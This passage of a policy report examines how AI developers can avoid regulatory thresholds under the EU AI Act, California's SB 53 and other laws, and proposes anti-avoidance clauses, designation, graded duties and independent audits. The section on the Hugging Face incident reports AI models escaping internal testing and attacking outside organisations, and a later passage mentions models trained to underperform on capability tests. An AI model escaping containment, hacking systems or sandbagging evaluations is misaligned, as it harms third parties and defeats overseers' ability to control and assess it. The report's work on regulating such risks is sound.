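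Observed use is the best evidence of what a model is for, but the threshold should be the number of people assessed rather than hiring's share of total use. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, rank job applicants. A small hiring service has 500 conversations a day, all about applicants. A rule that applied when hiring reached 1% of a system's use would cover the small service and miss the chatbot, which ranks applicants twenty times as often.

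Counting them is difficult. Suppose the provider uses a program that detects 90% of the hiring conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 9,000 conversations and wrongly flag 99,900, so only about 8% of the flags would be right. Staff can correct the estimate by reading a random sample, but this intrudes on users' privacy, and some business customers pay for a service that promises not to read their data. If customers run the model on their own computers, the developer has no records. A provider might also decide not to look, to avoid learning anything that would move it into a higher tier.

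Deployers can fill some of these gaps, because an employer knows which system it used to rank its applicants. A rule could require the employer to report the system to the authority, which would combine the reports for each model. Once those reports covered more than a set number of people a month, the provider would have a few months to block the use effectively or meet the high-risk duties. Until then, the provider's stated purpose would decide the tier. The drafter could apply the foreseeability test from the start to a short list of uses, such as sexual deepfakes, because evidence of those uses would come only after people had been harmed.

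## Choosing what the threshold applies to: model, company, internal use or research

If a bicycle maker ships a fast controller in a separate box, even a perfect speed test will miss it, because the inspector tests only the bicycle. AI developers can also change what an authority examines. A frontier rule can apply to a model, to the product built on it, or to the company behind both, and each choice leaves something out. A developer may also stay outside a rule without changing the model, by letting only its own staff use it or by using it only for research.

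### Model, product or company

Suppose a coding service runs 40 AI agents at once, all copies of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is below the EU's threshold, and counting all 40 copies doesn't raise the total because they came from one training run. Even if the agents together can do what a model above the threshold can, a rule about single models wouldn't cover them. A rule about products could, since an evaluator would test the agents together with their tools.

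One model can be inside hundreds of products. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* compares such models to building blocks, which become AI systems once someone adds parts such as a user interface. The company that adds the interface rarely knows how the developer trained the model, so it would struggle to find a dangerous tendency that training produced. A threshold that applies only to products also misses a model that its developer never sells.

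Dean Ball called compute thresholds ineffective in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead that frontier rules apply mainly to large AI developers and cover all their risky activities. Some risks have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or a hostile employee might sabotage the company's security. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, even if each could pass its own test. For example, a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge might be combined with a much weaker model that has it.

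AI developers have been compared to banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

Company-level rules also avoid the question of what counts as a new model. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found and the precautions it had taken, and would report big decisions in between, whatever it called the release. A company that is already covered also has less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities than one that would become covered by finding them.

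Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This is somewhat at odds with Ball's earlier objection to compute thresholds, because research spending is also a cost that firms like to cut. Revenue is harder to give up, although American banks did forgo about a tenth of their assets to stay under $10 billion.

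### Three objections to company-level rules

A developer that spends $1.8 billion could split the work between two companies that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that existing law can already deal with this. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal status, labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer, and bank regulators ask whether firms are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect bad-faith splits to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That seems right for subsidiaries, but less so for firms linked only by funding.

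Company-level rules work less well for small firms. If dangerous abilities spread, a company with a $50 million budget could release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a $1 billion trigger would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Company-level rules therefore still need a capability threshold that applies to developers of any size.

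The opposite mistake is to cover a large company whose models are harmless. The sample clause reduces this risk by counting only work on broadly capable models, which excludes software such as an advertising company's ranking system. It would still cover a company that spent $1.2 billion and ended up well behind the leaders. Covering such a company does less harm than missing a dangerous model, because the company can afford some paperwork, but the possibility is a reason to keep the duties light for companies that have built nothing dangerous.

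### California's $500 million test

SB 53 combines the two approaches. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. As in New York, only large developers must publish a risk framework. In California, the framework must cover the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

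An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A large company therefore gains nothing by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. But the act doesn't define control, and much of the money in AI comes from investors who don't own the companies they fund.

Suppose a laboratory with $40 million in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a large AI company with $20 billion in revenue pays the $1.5 billion training cost.

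| What the funder does | Revenue that counts | Is the laboratory "large"? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the laboratory | $20.04 billion | Yes |
| Buys 30% of the shares, with no say in how the laboratory is run | $40 million | No |
| Buys 30% of the shares and can appoint most of the directors | $20.04 billion | Probably, since this looks like control |
| Buys no shares and pays $1.5 billion for research services | $1.54 billion | Yes, from the following year |

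The money, the model and the danger are the same in every row. An investment isn't revenue, so a laboratory can take billions from shareholders and keep its revenue below $500 million until it has something to sell. The passive investor could even hold the exclusive right to use the finished model. California might argue that the funder "initiated" the training and so is a frontier developer, but the wording doesn't settle whether that is correct.

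Minority investments are common, and most investors simply want a return. Rather than cover all of them, a drafter can treat a funder as an affiliate if it both pays for most of a model's training and has the exclusive right to use the model. This applies the lesson of the banks' conduits. Requiring both conditions would exclude cloud companies that give computing credits to start-ups.

The affiliate rule should also apply to training. In SB 53 it is part of the revenue test, so it doesn't expressly combine the work of two sister companies that each train one stage of a model. A spending test could also serve as an alternative to the revenue test. The laboratory would then be covered in all four rows if it spent the $1.5 billion within a year.

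### When internal use brings a model under the AI Act

Internal deployment means making a model or system available for use inside the developer's own company. GPT-4 was in use inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Other models may never be released.

The AI Act has different tests for systems and models. A system, such as a coding agent, comes under the Act when its provider places it on the EU market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A general-purpose model comes under the Act only when its provider places it on the market. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity. The systemic-risk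 duties apply to models, so a frontier developer needs to know when a model it uses internally counts as being on the market.

Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, connects the two tests. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. Suppose an American developer gives its staff in Paris a coding agent built on an unreleased model. The agent is for the developer's own use in the Union, so the model arguably counts as placed on the market. If only the staff in California have the agent, this argument fails, though an authority could still try to apply the Act's separate rule on systems whose output is used in the Union. The developer could therefore weaken the case for coverage by switching off access in Paris.

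The recital also has an exception for a company's own model in purely internal processes, as long as they aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover internal use. But the Commission's guidelines, as Freshfields summarises them, treat a model as on the market if internal processes that use it are essential to a product or service, or affect people's rights in the EU. The likely results are:

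| What the developer does with an unreleased model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests it before anyone uses it | Outside the Act |
| Builds and uses it only for a scientific study | Outside the Act |
| Lets staff in Europe use it to write code for the next product | Disputed |
| Uses it to run an essential part of a service sold in the EU | Covered |
| Uses it to screen job applicants in the EU | Covered |

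The dispute over coding depends on the word "essential". A developer can say that its engineers could write the code themselves, but that argument weakens as the model does more of the work. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites AI companies' own statements that AI is heavily involved in their research, and argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is out of scope.

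Recital 97 also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which favours coverage. Taken alone, this would override the exception for those models. But a recital only helps to interpret the Act's articles, and the article on scope covers models only when a provider places them on the market. Apollo Research sets out several readings that would include internal systems, but accepts that such systems are "not obviously" in scope.

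### What the research exemptions cover

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption depends on when the work is done, so it covers commercial work as much as scientific work. Apollo Research reads it as covering everything from early experiments to the last stage of training, and ending when the model or system is first deployed, even internally.

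The exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on purpose and has no time limit. It covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's model for studying how proteins fold would qualify if nobody used it for anything else. A model that designs training methods for its developer's next chatbot is harder to classify. The developer can argue that finding a better method is science, whoever profits from it. An authority can answer that the aim is to build a product, and that the Act's preamble gives product-oriented research a separate exclusion, which ends once the product is on the market or in service.

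Yew and colleagues note that the exemption exists to support innovation. A researcher who had to complete a full risk assessment before each experiment would run fewer of them, including experiments on safety. But the exemption depends on why someone built the model, which doesn't determine how dangerous its capabilities are.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI models escaped during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. One was a research model for internal use only, and OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, found that it "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing that summer and attacked three organisations.

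OpenAI reported its breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

The Commission then used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't escape. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

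No formal investigation had opened by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and thought it a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service". The definition supports him, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended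 purpose, and nobody supplied these models to Hugging Face.

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act's main duties are to assess and reduce risks in advance. Under this argument, they would begin only when a model escapes, so the developer would have had no duty to prevent the escape. The testing exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that helps little, because the Act defines these as deliberate trials and the escape was an accident.

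The Commission has a better argument for models that providers plan to release. Pistillo points out that the provider of a covered model must manage systemic risk over the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. Once such a model is on the EU market, the Commission could ask how the provider tested it. The argument is much weaker for a model that nobody plans to release. If it fails for those models, a developer could have fewer duties for its most capable model than for a weaker one it is about to sell.

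Relying on an exemption isn't proof of gaming. If the courts side with Scannell, a company that relied on the exclusion will have applied the law correctly. A developer may keep a model internal because it is unfinished, or because it is too dangerous to sell, a decision the law should encourage. A developer would be gaming the law if it kept calling a finished model a test version while staff used it for everyday work.

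### When the duties should begin

A drafter can avoid most of this dispute by tying each duty to an event inside the company instead of to the market.

| Trigger | Duties that could begin | Would it have covered OpenAI's internal-only model in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run planned to cross the compute threshold | Notify the authority, secure the model, contain risky tests, report incidents | Yes, if the plan was above the threshold |
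| First internal use | Test capabilities, assess the risks of internal use, monitor that use | Only if staff also used the model for other work |
| Release | Publish test results, guard against misuse by customers | No |

The start of training is easy to date, because the developer has to reserve thousands of chips, and SB 53 already uses it to decide who is a frontier developer. The notice given at that point should be short, because some runs fail and others never lead to a product. It should also be confidential, because rivals would like to know each other's plans. The duty to contain risky tests has to begin at the start of training too. OpenAI's models escaped during testing, so a rule that began with the first internal use and exempted testing would not have covered the incident.

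The rule could define first internal use as the first time anyone uses the model's output for something other than evaluating or improving that same model. An engineer who gives the model 500 test questions wouldn't trigger the duties, but one who asks it to write payroll software, or to help train its successor, would. To keep developers from delaying the duties by testing indefinitely, the duties could also begin 60 days after the main training run ends, unless the developer has stored the model and nobody is running it. With GPT-4, this trigger could have brought the duties forward by up to six months.

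The duty to manage the risks of internal use should apply to smaller frontier developers too. SB 53 imposes it only on large ones, so a large company could leave its most dangerous research to a smaller laboratory that it funds but does not control.

The research exemption can then be much narrower. A drafter could exempt genuine research from release duties but keep the rules on containment and incident reports for any model above the compute threshold. Few universities could afford to train such a model, so this would burden little academic work. The duty to report should apply whenever a model causes harm outside the company, at any stage. That would give the Commission official's position a clear legal basis, at least for reporting. According to Euronews, the Commission's scientific advisers raised a concern in October that many incidents may go unreported, and this duty would help with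 that too.

None of these triggers gives the EU much power over a model that a company trains and uses entirely in California. The EU could demand records from the start of training before allowing a release in Europe, but that would not affect a developer that never plans to release there. Unless the model's output reaches Europe, the duties have to come from the law of the place where the company trains or runs it.

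## Adding anti-avoidance rules, outside checks and graded duties

Compute, capability and use-based thresholds all leave firms some way to avoid regulation, however carefully they are drafted. Drafters can support any of them with rules that don't depend on what the threshold measures. Some of these rules let an authority regulate a firm that has got below the threshold. Others make getting below it less profitable or easier to detect.

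### Apple's three browsers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with customers. Under one of its main tests, a service such as a browser or an app store is presumed to be an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The duties apply service by service, so a company gains if it can divide one large service into several small ones.

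Article 13(1) forbids a company from splitting a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get under the numerical thresholds. The European Commission can still designate the company as a gatekeeper despite such a split. This power probably matters more than the ban, because it removes the benefit of splitting even if nobody pays a fine. The Commission can also demand any information it needs to find out whether a company has split a service this way.

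In July 2023, Apple told the European Commission that its Safari browser was three separate browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version reached the thresholds. The Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) records Apple's argument that people browse different things on different devices, and that the iPad and Mac versions had a sidebar that the iPhone version lacked. The Commission answered that people use Safari on every device to reach web pages, and that bookmarks and passwords move between the versions. It also quoted Apple's website, which advertised "Same Safari. Different device". In September 2023, the Commission designated Safari as a single browser.

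This is weaker evidence for anti-avoidance clauses than it first appears. The Commission cited Article 13 only in its summary of the law. It based its finding on a counting rule in the act's annex, which treats two services of the same type as separate only if people or businesses use them for different purposes. Applying that rule required no proof of motive. Apple had also conceded that the iPhone version met the thresholds alone, so winning would have exempted only the other two versions. Apple had made Safari for both Macs and iPhones since 2007, so the Commission would have struggled to prove that Apple split it to escape a 2022 law.

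Apple didn't contest the Safari decision in court, but it did contest a similar finding that its five app stores were one service. The EU General Court rejected that challenge on 8 July (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). The judges cited Article 13 as a reason to let the Commission consider every relevant fact when it decides whether several services are one. Article 13 therefore helped justify a broad reading of the counting rule, though it didn't decide the case.

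### General rules in tax law

Article 13(1) covers only splitting. Tax authorities have broader clauses that cover any artificial arrangement. The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage if obtaining it was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to act under the tax rules concerned. The authority must ask for an independent panel's opinion before using the rule. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion.

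Critics of anti-avoidance rules object that people should be able to tell from the text what they owe. In a 1936 case about the Duke of Westminster's payments to his gardener, the House of Lords upheld everyone's right to arrange their affairs to pay less tax. The objection is at least as strong for AI, because a developer could spend $100 million on training before learning that the authority would disregard its arrangement.

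A drafter can make the clause more predictable by using numbers. The EU charges anti-dumping duties on some goods that foreign makers sell too cheaply, and an importer might avoid them by bringing in the parts and assembling the goods itself. Under the anti-dumping regulation's *Article 13 Circumvention*, this can count as circumvention only if the assembly started or grew substantially around the time of the investigation and at least 60% of the parts by value come from the country subject to the duties. It never counts if the value added in assembly is more than 25% of the manufacturing cost. An importer can check most of this in its own accounts, but it can also stay outside the rule by buying only 59% of its parts from that country. Precise wording can also leave gaps. According to a newsletter on Mondaq, a 2026 judgment may leave some businesses that finish a single imported input outside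 the EU clause, whereas Indian law expressly covers them.

For AI, the drafter can write the known avoidance methods into the definitions and add a general clause for the rest. That clause should apply if avoiding the duties was one of the main purposes of the arrangement and the arrangement didn't make the model materially less dangerous. The authority would have to prove the first condition, as prosecutors do in structuring cases. The developer could defeat the second by showing that it had trained a weaker model. Developers should also be able to get a binding opinion before training, within, say, 30 days of asking. Advance opinions take staff time, and developers may use them to find out how far they can go, but the authority would learn about new arrangements before anyone used them.

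### Designation, and several ways into the tier

An authority can also place a named product or firm in a tier regardless of its result on the numerical test. This is called designation, and it requires no proof of motive.

The Commission used this power after accepting part of Apple's argument. It agreed that the iPhone and iPad have separate operating systems, because an operating system controls particular hardware. This left the iPad's system, iPadOS, below the thresholds. The Commission opened an investigation and designated iPadOS in April 2024. It found that the number of business users exceeded the threshold, the number of other users was close to it and rising, and both groups would find it hard to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued European Commission ruling designating Apple's iPadOS as a core platform service*. The duties began in March 2024 for the iPhone's system.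 The law firm Pinsent Masons gives a deadline of late October for iPadOS, so the separate classification delayed the duties by less than eight months.

If a company seriously obstructs an investigation and ignores a warning, the Commission may still designate it based on the facts available. A frontier AI law would need the same provision because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

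The drafter can write several tests into the law and apply the duties to any model that meets at least one. Suppose a compute test misses 30% of dangerous models and a capability test misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of dangerous models escape both. A law that required a model to meet both tests, as the first American chip rule did with its two limits, would cover 56%. A developer that wants to avoid the duties also has to pay to get under every test, which raises *V* in the earlier inequality.

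These figures are optimistic because one trick can defeat two tests, and a developer that trains its model to underperform on the capability test may also undercount its compute. Overlapping tests also cover more harmless models. If each test wrongly covers 10% of them, the two together cover 19%. A developer therefore needs a way to argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier. The European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) describes a successful argument of this kind: people in the EU use Apple Maps relatively little, and Apple's advertising business is very small there.

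### What an appeal can correct

The main danger of designation is that an authority will use it carelessly, or against a company it dislikes. A case about Facebook Marketplace shows that courts can correct such misuse. Marketplace had no official count of business users, so the Commission counted "power sellers", meaning users who posted at least 28 listings in a month, mostly in one category. There were over 100,000 each year from 2020 to 2022, more than ten times the threshold.

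On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category, and five for vehicles and property. Marketplace no longer had any business users by the Commission's measure. Article 13(1) doesn't obviously cover this, because Meta hadn't split anything.

The Commission designated Marketplace anyway. It wrote that someone who listed 20 pieces of furniture a month could still be a business, depending on the facts, but it didn't say which facts, and it described the limits as a future plan. In June 2026 the EU General Court annulled the designation in *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission* (2026), holding that the Commission should have considered the service as it was on the day of the decision and given proper reasons. By the time of the hearing the Commission had better arguments, such as that 20 listings a month makes 240 a year and that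 one listing can offer many items, but they couldn't save the designation because they weren't in the decision.

The judgment doesn't settle whether Meta gamed the threshold. The limit may have driven traders away, in which case fewer businesses depended on Marketplace and the act had less to protect. But if the traders stayed and posted 20 listings instead of 28, little changed except the count. An authority that must use a stand-in measure can avoid this problem by stating from the start that the measure is only evidence and naming the other evidence it will accept.

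The ruling that corrected the designation came 33 months after it was made, although the Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list by then, as Pinsent Masons' *Court gives guidance on EU Digital Markets Act ‘gatekeeper’ designations* notes. A frontier model could be obsolete in that time. A drafter could require appeals to go first to an expert panel with a 30-day deadline. During the appeal, the developer would have to keep the model secure and continue testing it, but wouldn't have to publish anything, because publication can't be undone.

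### Replacing one jump with several steps

Suppose crossing a single compute threshold triggers duties that cost a developer €30 million, and each 1% the developer cuts from its planned training compute reduces its profit by €1 million. The developer gains from getting below the threshold if that takes a cut of less than 30%, so it will trim any model planned at less than about 1.43 times the threshold. The drafter could instead spread the same duties over several thresholds, with the highest set where the single one was.

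| Design | Most a developer can gain at one threshold | Models worth trimming | Duties that remain just below the top threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of €30 million | €30 million | Up to 43% above the threshold | None |
| Three steps of €10 million | €10 million | Up to 11% above each threshold | €20 million |
| Six steps of €5 million | €5 million | Up to 5% above each threshold | €25 million |

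Dividing the duties into three steps barely reduces the number of developers that trim their models, because three narrow ranges hold nearly as many models as one wide one, assuming that as many models lie between 1 and 2 times a given size as between 2 and 4 times. But the average cut falls from about 16% to 5%, and a developer that stays below the top threshold still has two-thirds of the duties.

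Dividing the duties into more steps leads to more disputes about measurement. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%. About 27% of models would be within 30% of a threshold if there were one threshold for every tenfold increase in compute, and about 81% would be if there were three. Each dispute would be over €10 million instead of €30 million, but the authority would need staff to settle many more of them. The lower steps also bring in smaller developers who would fall below a single high threshold.

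Some duties can't be divided. Two-thirds of a security system, for example, doesn't protect a model. The drafter can start with whole duties that take little effort, such as notification, and add testing and then full security at higher thresholds. Other duties can increase gradually. An authority could require one more day of outside testing for each additional 10²⁵ operations, for example, so that no developer would save much by staying just below the next step.

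### Who chooses the auditor

An outside auditor can check a firm's self-classification, but not reliably if the auditor needs the firm's approval to get more work.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one:

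- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

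Central payment would be the easiest part to apply to AI. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that the authority would use to hire evaluators. Random assignment would also stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but few organisations can test a frontier model well, and their staff may hope to work for a developer. The authority could bar evaluators from taking jobs or contracts with a company for two years after testing its models. That would worsen the shortage of evaluators, so the authority might have to pay them more.

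Repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can put the same instrument in the same chimney, but a model's score depends on elicitation. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format switched leading models between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree. In Levy and Perl's proposed certification scheme, a second test uses the same permitted failure rate and range of inputs as the first, and either confirms or defeats the certificate. A check on a capability test would similarly need the same tools, settings and number of attempts, plus a stated tolerance.

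Nobody should expect the 80% figure to carry over to AI, because false reports were normal in Gujarat before the experiment and there is no comparable measurement of how often AI evaluators report falsely. Developers will also object that giving more teams access to an unreleased model makes theft more likely. Evaluators could work on the developer's own secure computers, as long as the developer couldn't see the test questions in advance.

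### Filed reasons, reviews and whistleblowers

A company that decides its product is below a threshold usually proceeds without telling the authority, which never learns that there was a decision to check. The rules can require any company near the threshold to file its reasons before it acts, with supporting records and a named executive's signature. This adds little work for a careful company, which will have worked out its reasons anyway. It also makes it hard for a company to invent a better explanation after an incident.

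The authority then must choose which filings to review. Random selection seems fair and is hard to predict, but it can waste inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff had a good idea of which factories were dirtiest, and the paper estimates that the inspections they chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. For AI, an authority could choose most reviews by suspicion, with a minority chosen at random to estimate how often ordinary filings are wrong.

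Higher fines can't fully replace reviews. At a 10% chance of detection, the small exam-software company in the earlier example would gain from relabelling unless getting caught cost it €3.5 million, including the compliance bill. That is more than its yearly turnover. At a 50% chance, €700,000 would be enough to remove the gain.

The penalty should also depend on what the company disclosed. A company that filed all the relevant facts but wrongly concluded that the duties didn't apply could take them on from then on. One that left out a training stage could pay several times the cost it had avoided. If both were treated the same, a company worried about penalties would have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

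Employees often know about a false filing long before an inspector does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. Health care differs from the other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that rewards matter as well as protection.

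The main whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who keeps the compute logs may not qualify. A drafter could extend protection to anyone who helps to classify a model, including contractors. To address companies' worry that reports will expose trade secrets, the law can protect reports to the authority but not posts on social media. Rewards for whistleblowers may also need to be large, since a researcher with valuable shares in the company could lose more by speaking up than most employees would.

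### A clause tested against the five moves

Here is a short threshold clause of the kind a legislator might propose:

> A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must test it for dangerous capabilities before releasing it to the public.

It looks clear, but a developer could get around it with any of the five moves from the start of this report:

1. *Change the product.* The developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it in-house and releases a student distilled from it with 4 × 10²⁵.
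2. *Change its description.* It calls the release a "research preview" for 50,000 invited customers and argues that they aren't the public.
3. *Split it.* It trains two models with 7 × 10²⁵ operations each, one for code and one for everything else, and puts both behind the same chat window.
4. *Change how it is measured.* It reports 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and leaves out 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning.
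5. *Change who counts as responsible.* One company trains the model and its sister company releases it, so neither has done both.

A revised clause could read as follows:

> 1. A model is covered if (a) its training compute, at the top of the error range, exceeds 10²⁶ operations; (b) its developer distilled it from a covered model and has not shown that it is much less capable; (c) it passes the authority's warning tests for a listed dangerous capability; or (d) the authority designates it in a reasoned decision.
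> 2. Training compute includes every stage of training and all reused parameters. Models that a company offers as one service count as one model.
> 3. An evaluator chosen by the authority must test a covered model before anyone uses it for anything other than evaluating or improving that model.
> 4. This duty applies to the company that trains the model, to companies under common control with it, and to any company that pays for most of the training and has the exclusive right to use the result.
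> 5. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the authority and, if they think the model is not covered, file their reasons.
> 6. The authority may disregard an arrangement if avoiding this section was one of its main purposes, unless the developer shows that it made the model materially less dangerous.
> 7. A developer may appeal to an expert panel, which must decide within 30 days. Testing and security duties continue during the appeal.

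| Move | What answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Distil a large model | The presumption about students (1b) and the warning tests (1c) | A student of another company's model, if its developer hides the source |
| Call the release a preview | A duty that starts with the first working use (3) | Staff who describe ordinary work as evaluation |
| Put two models in one service | Counting them together (2) and the anti-avoidance rule (6) | A customer who buys two models separately and connects them |
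| Leave out a training stage | The full count (1a and 2) and filed reasons (5) | False records that no employee reports |
| Divide the work between companies | Common control and the rule for funders (4) | A funder with first use of the model for a year, but no exclusive right |

The revision also has drawbacks. Paragraph 2 would cover a harmless service that combined many small models, so its provider would need to use the appeal. Paragraph 5, a graded duty, gives a developer planning 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations a small reason to stop at 10²⁵. Notification takes little effort, though, so few developers would give up much to avoid it.

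A more serious gap is that a developer with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, without using any of the five moves, and never have to notify anyone. Paragraphs 1(c) and 1(d) would cover the model, but the authority would have to find out that it existed. The authority could test every model that becomes popular or appears on public leaderboards, whatever its size. That would catch a released model within weeks, but not one its developer kept private.

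Before passing the clause, the legislature could pay a few lawyers and engineers to look for ways around it, using Yew and colleagues' criteria for avoision. These reviewers should get the whole draft, including the definitions, because the original clause failed on ordinary words like "releases" and "public" as well as on its number.
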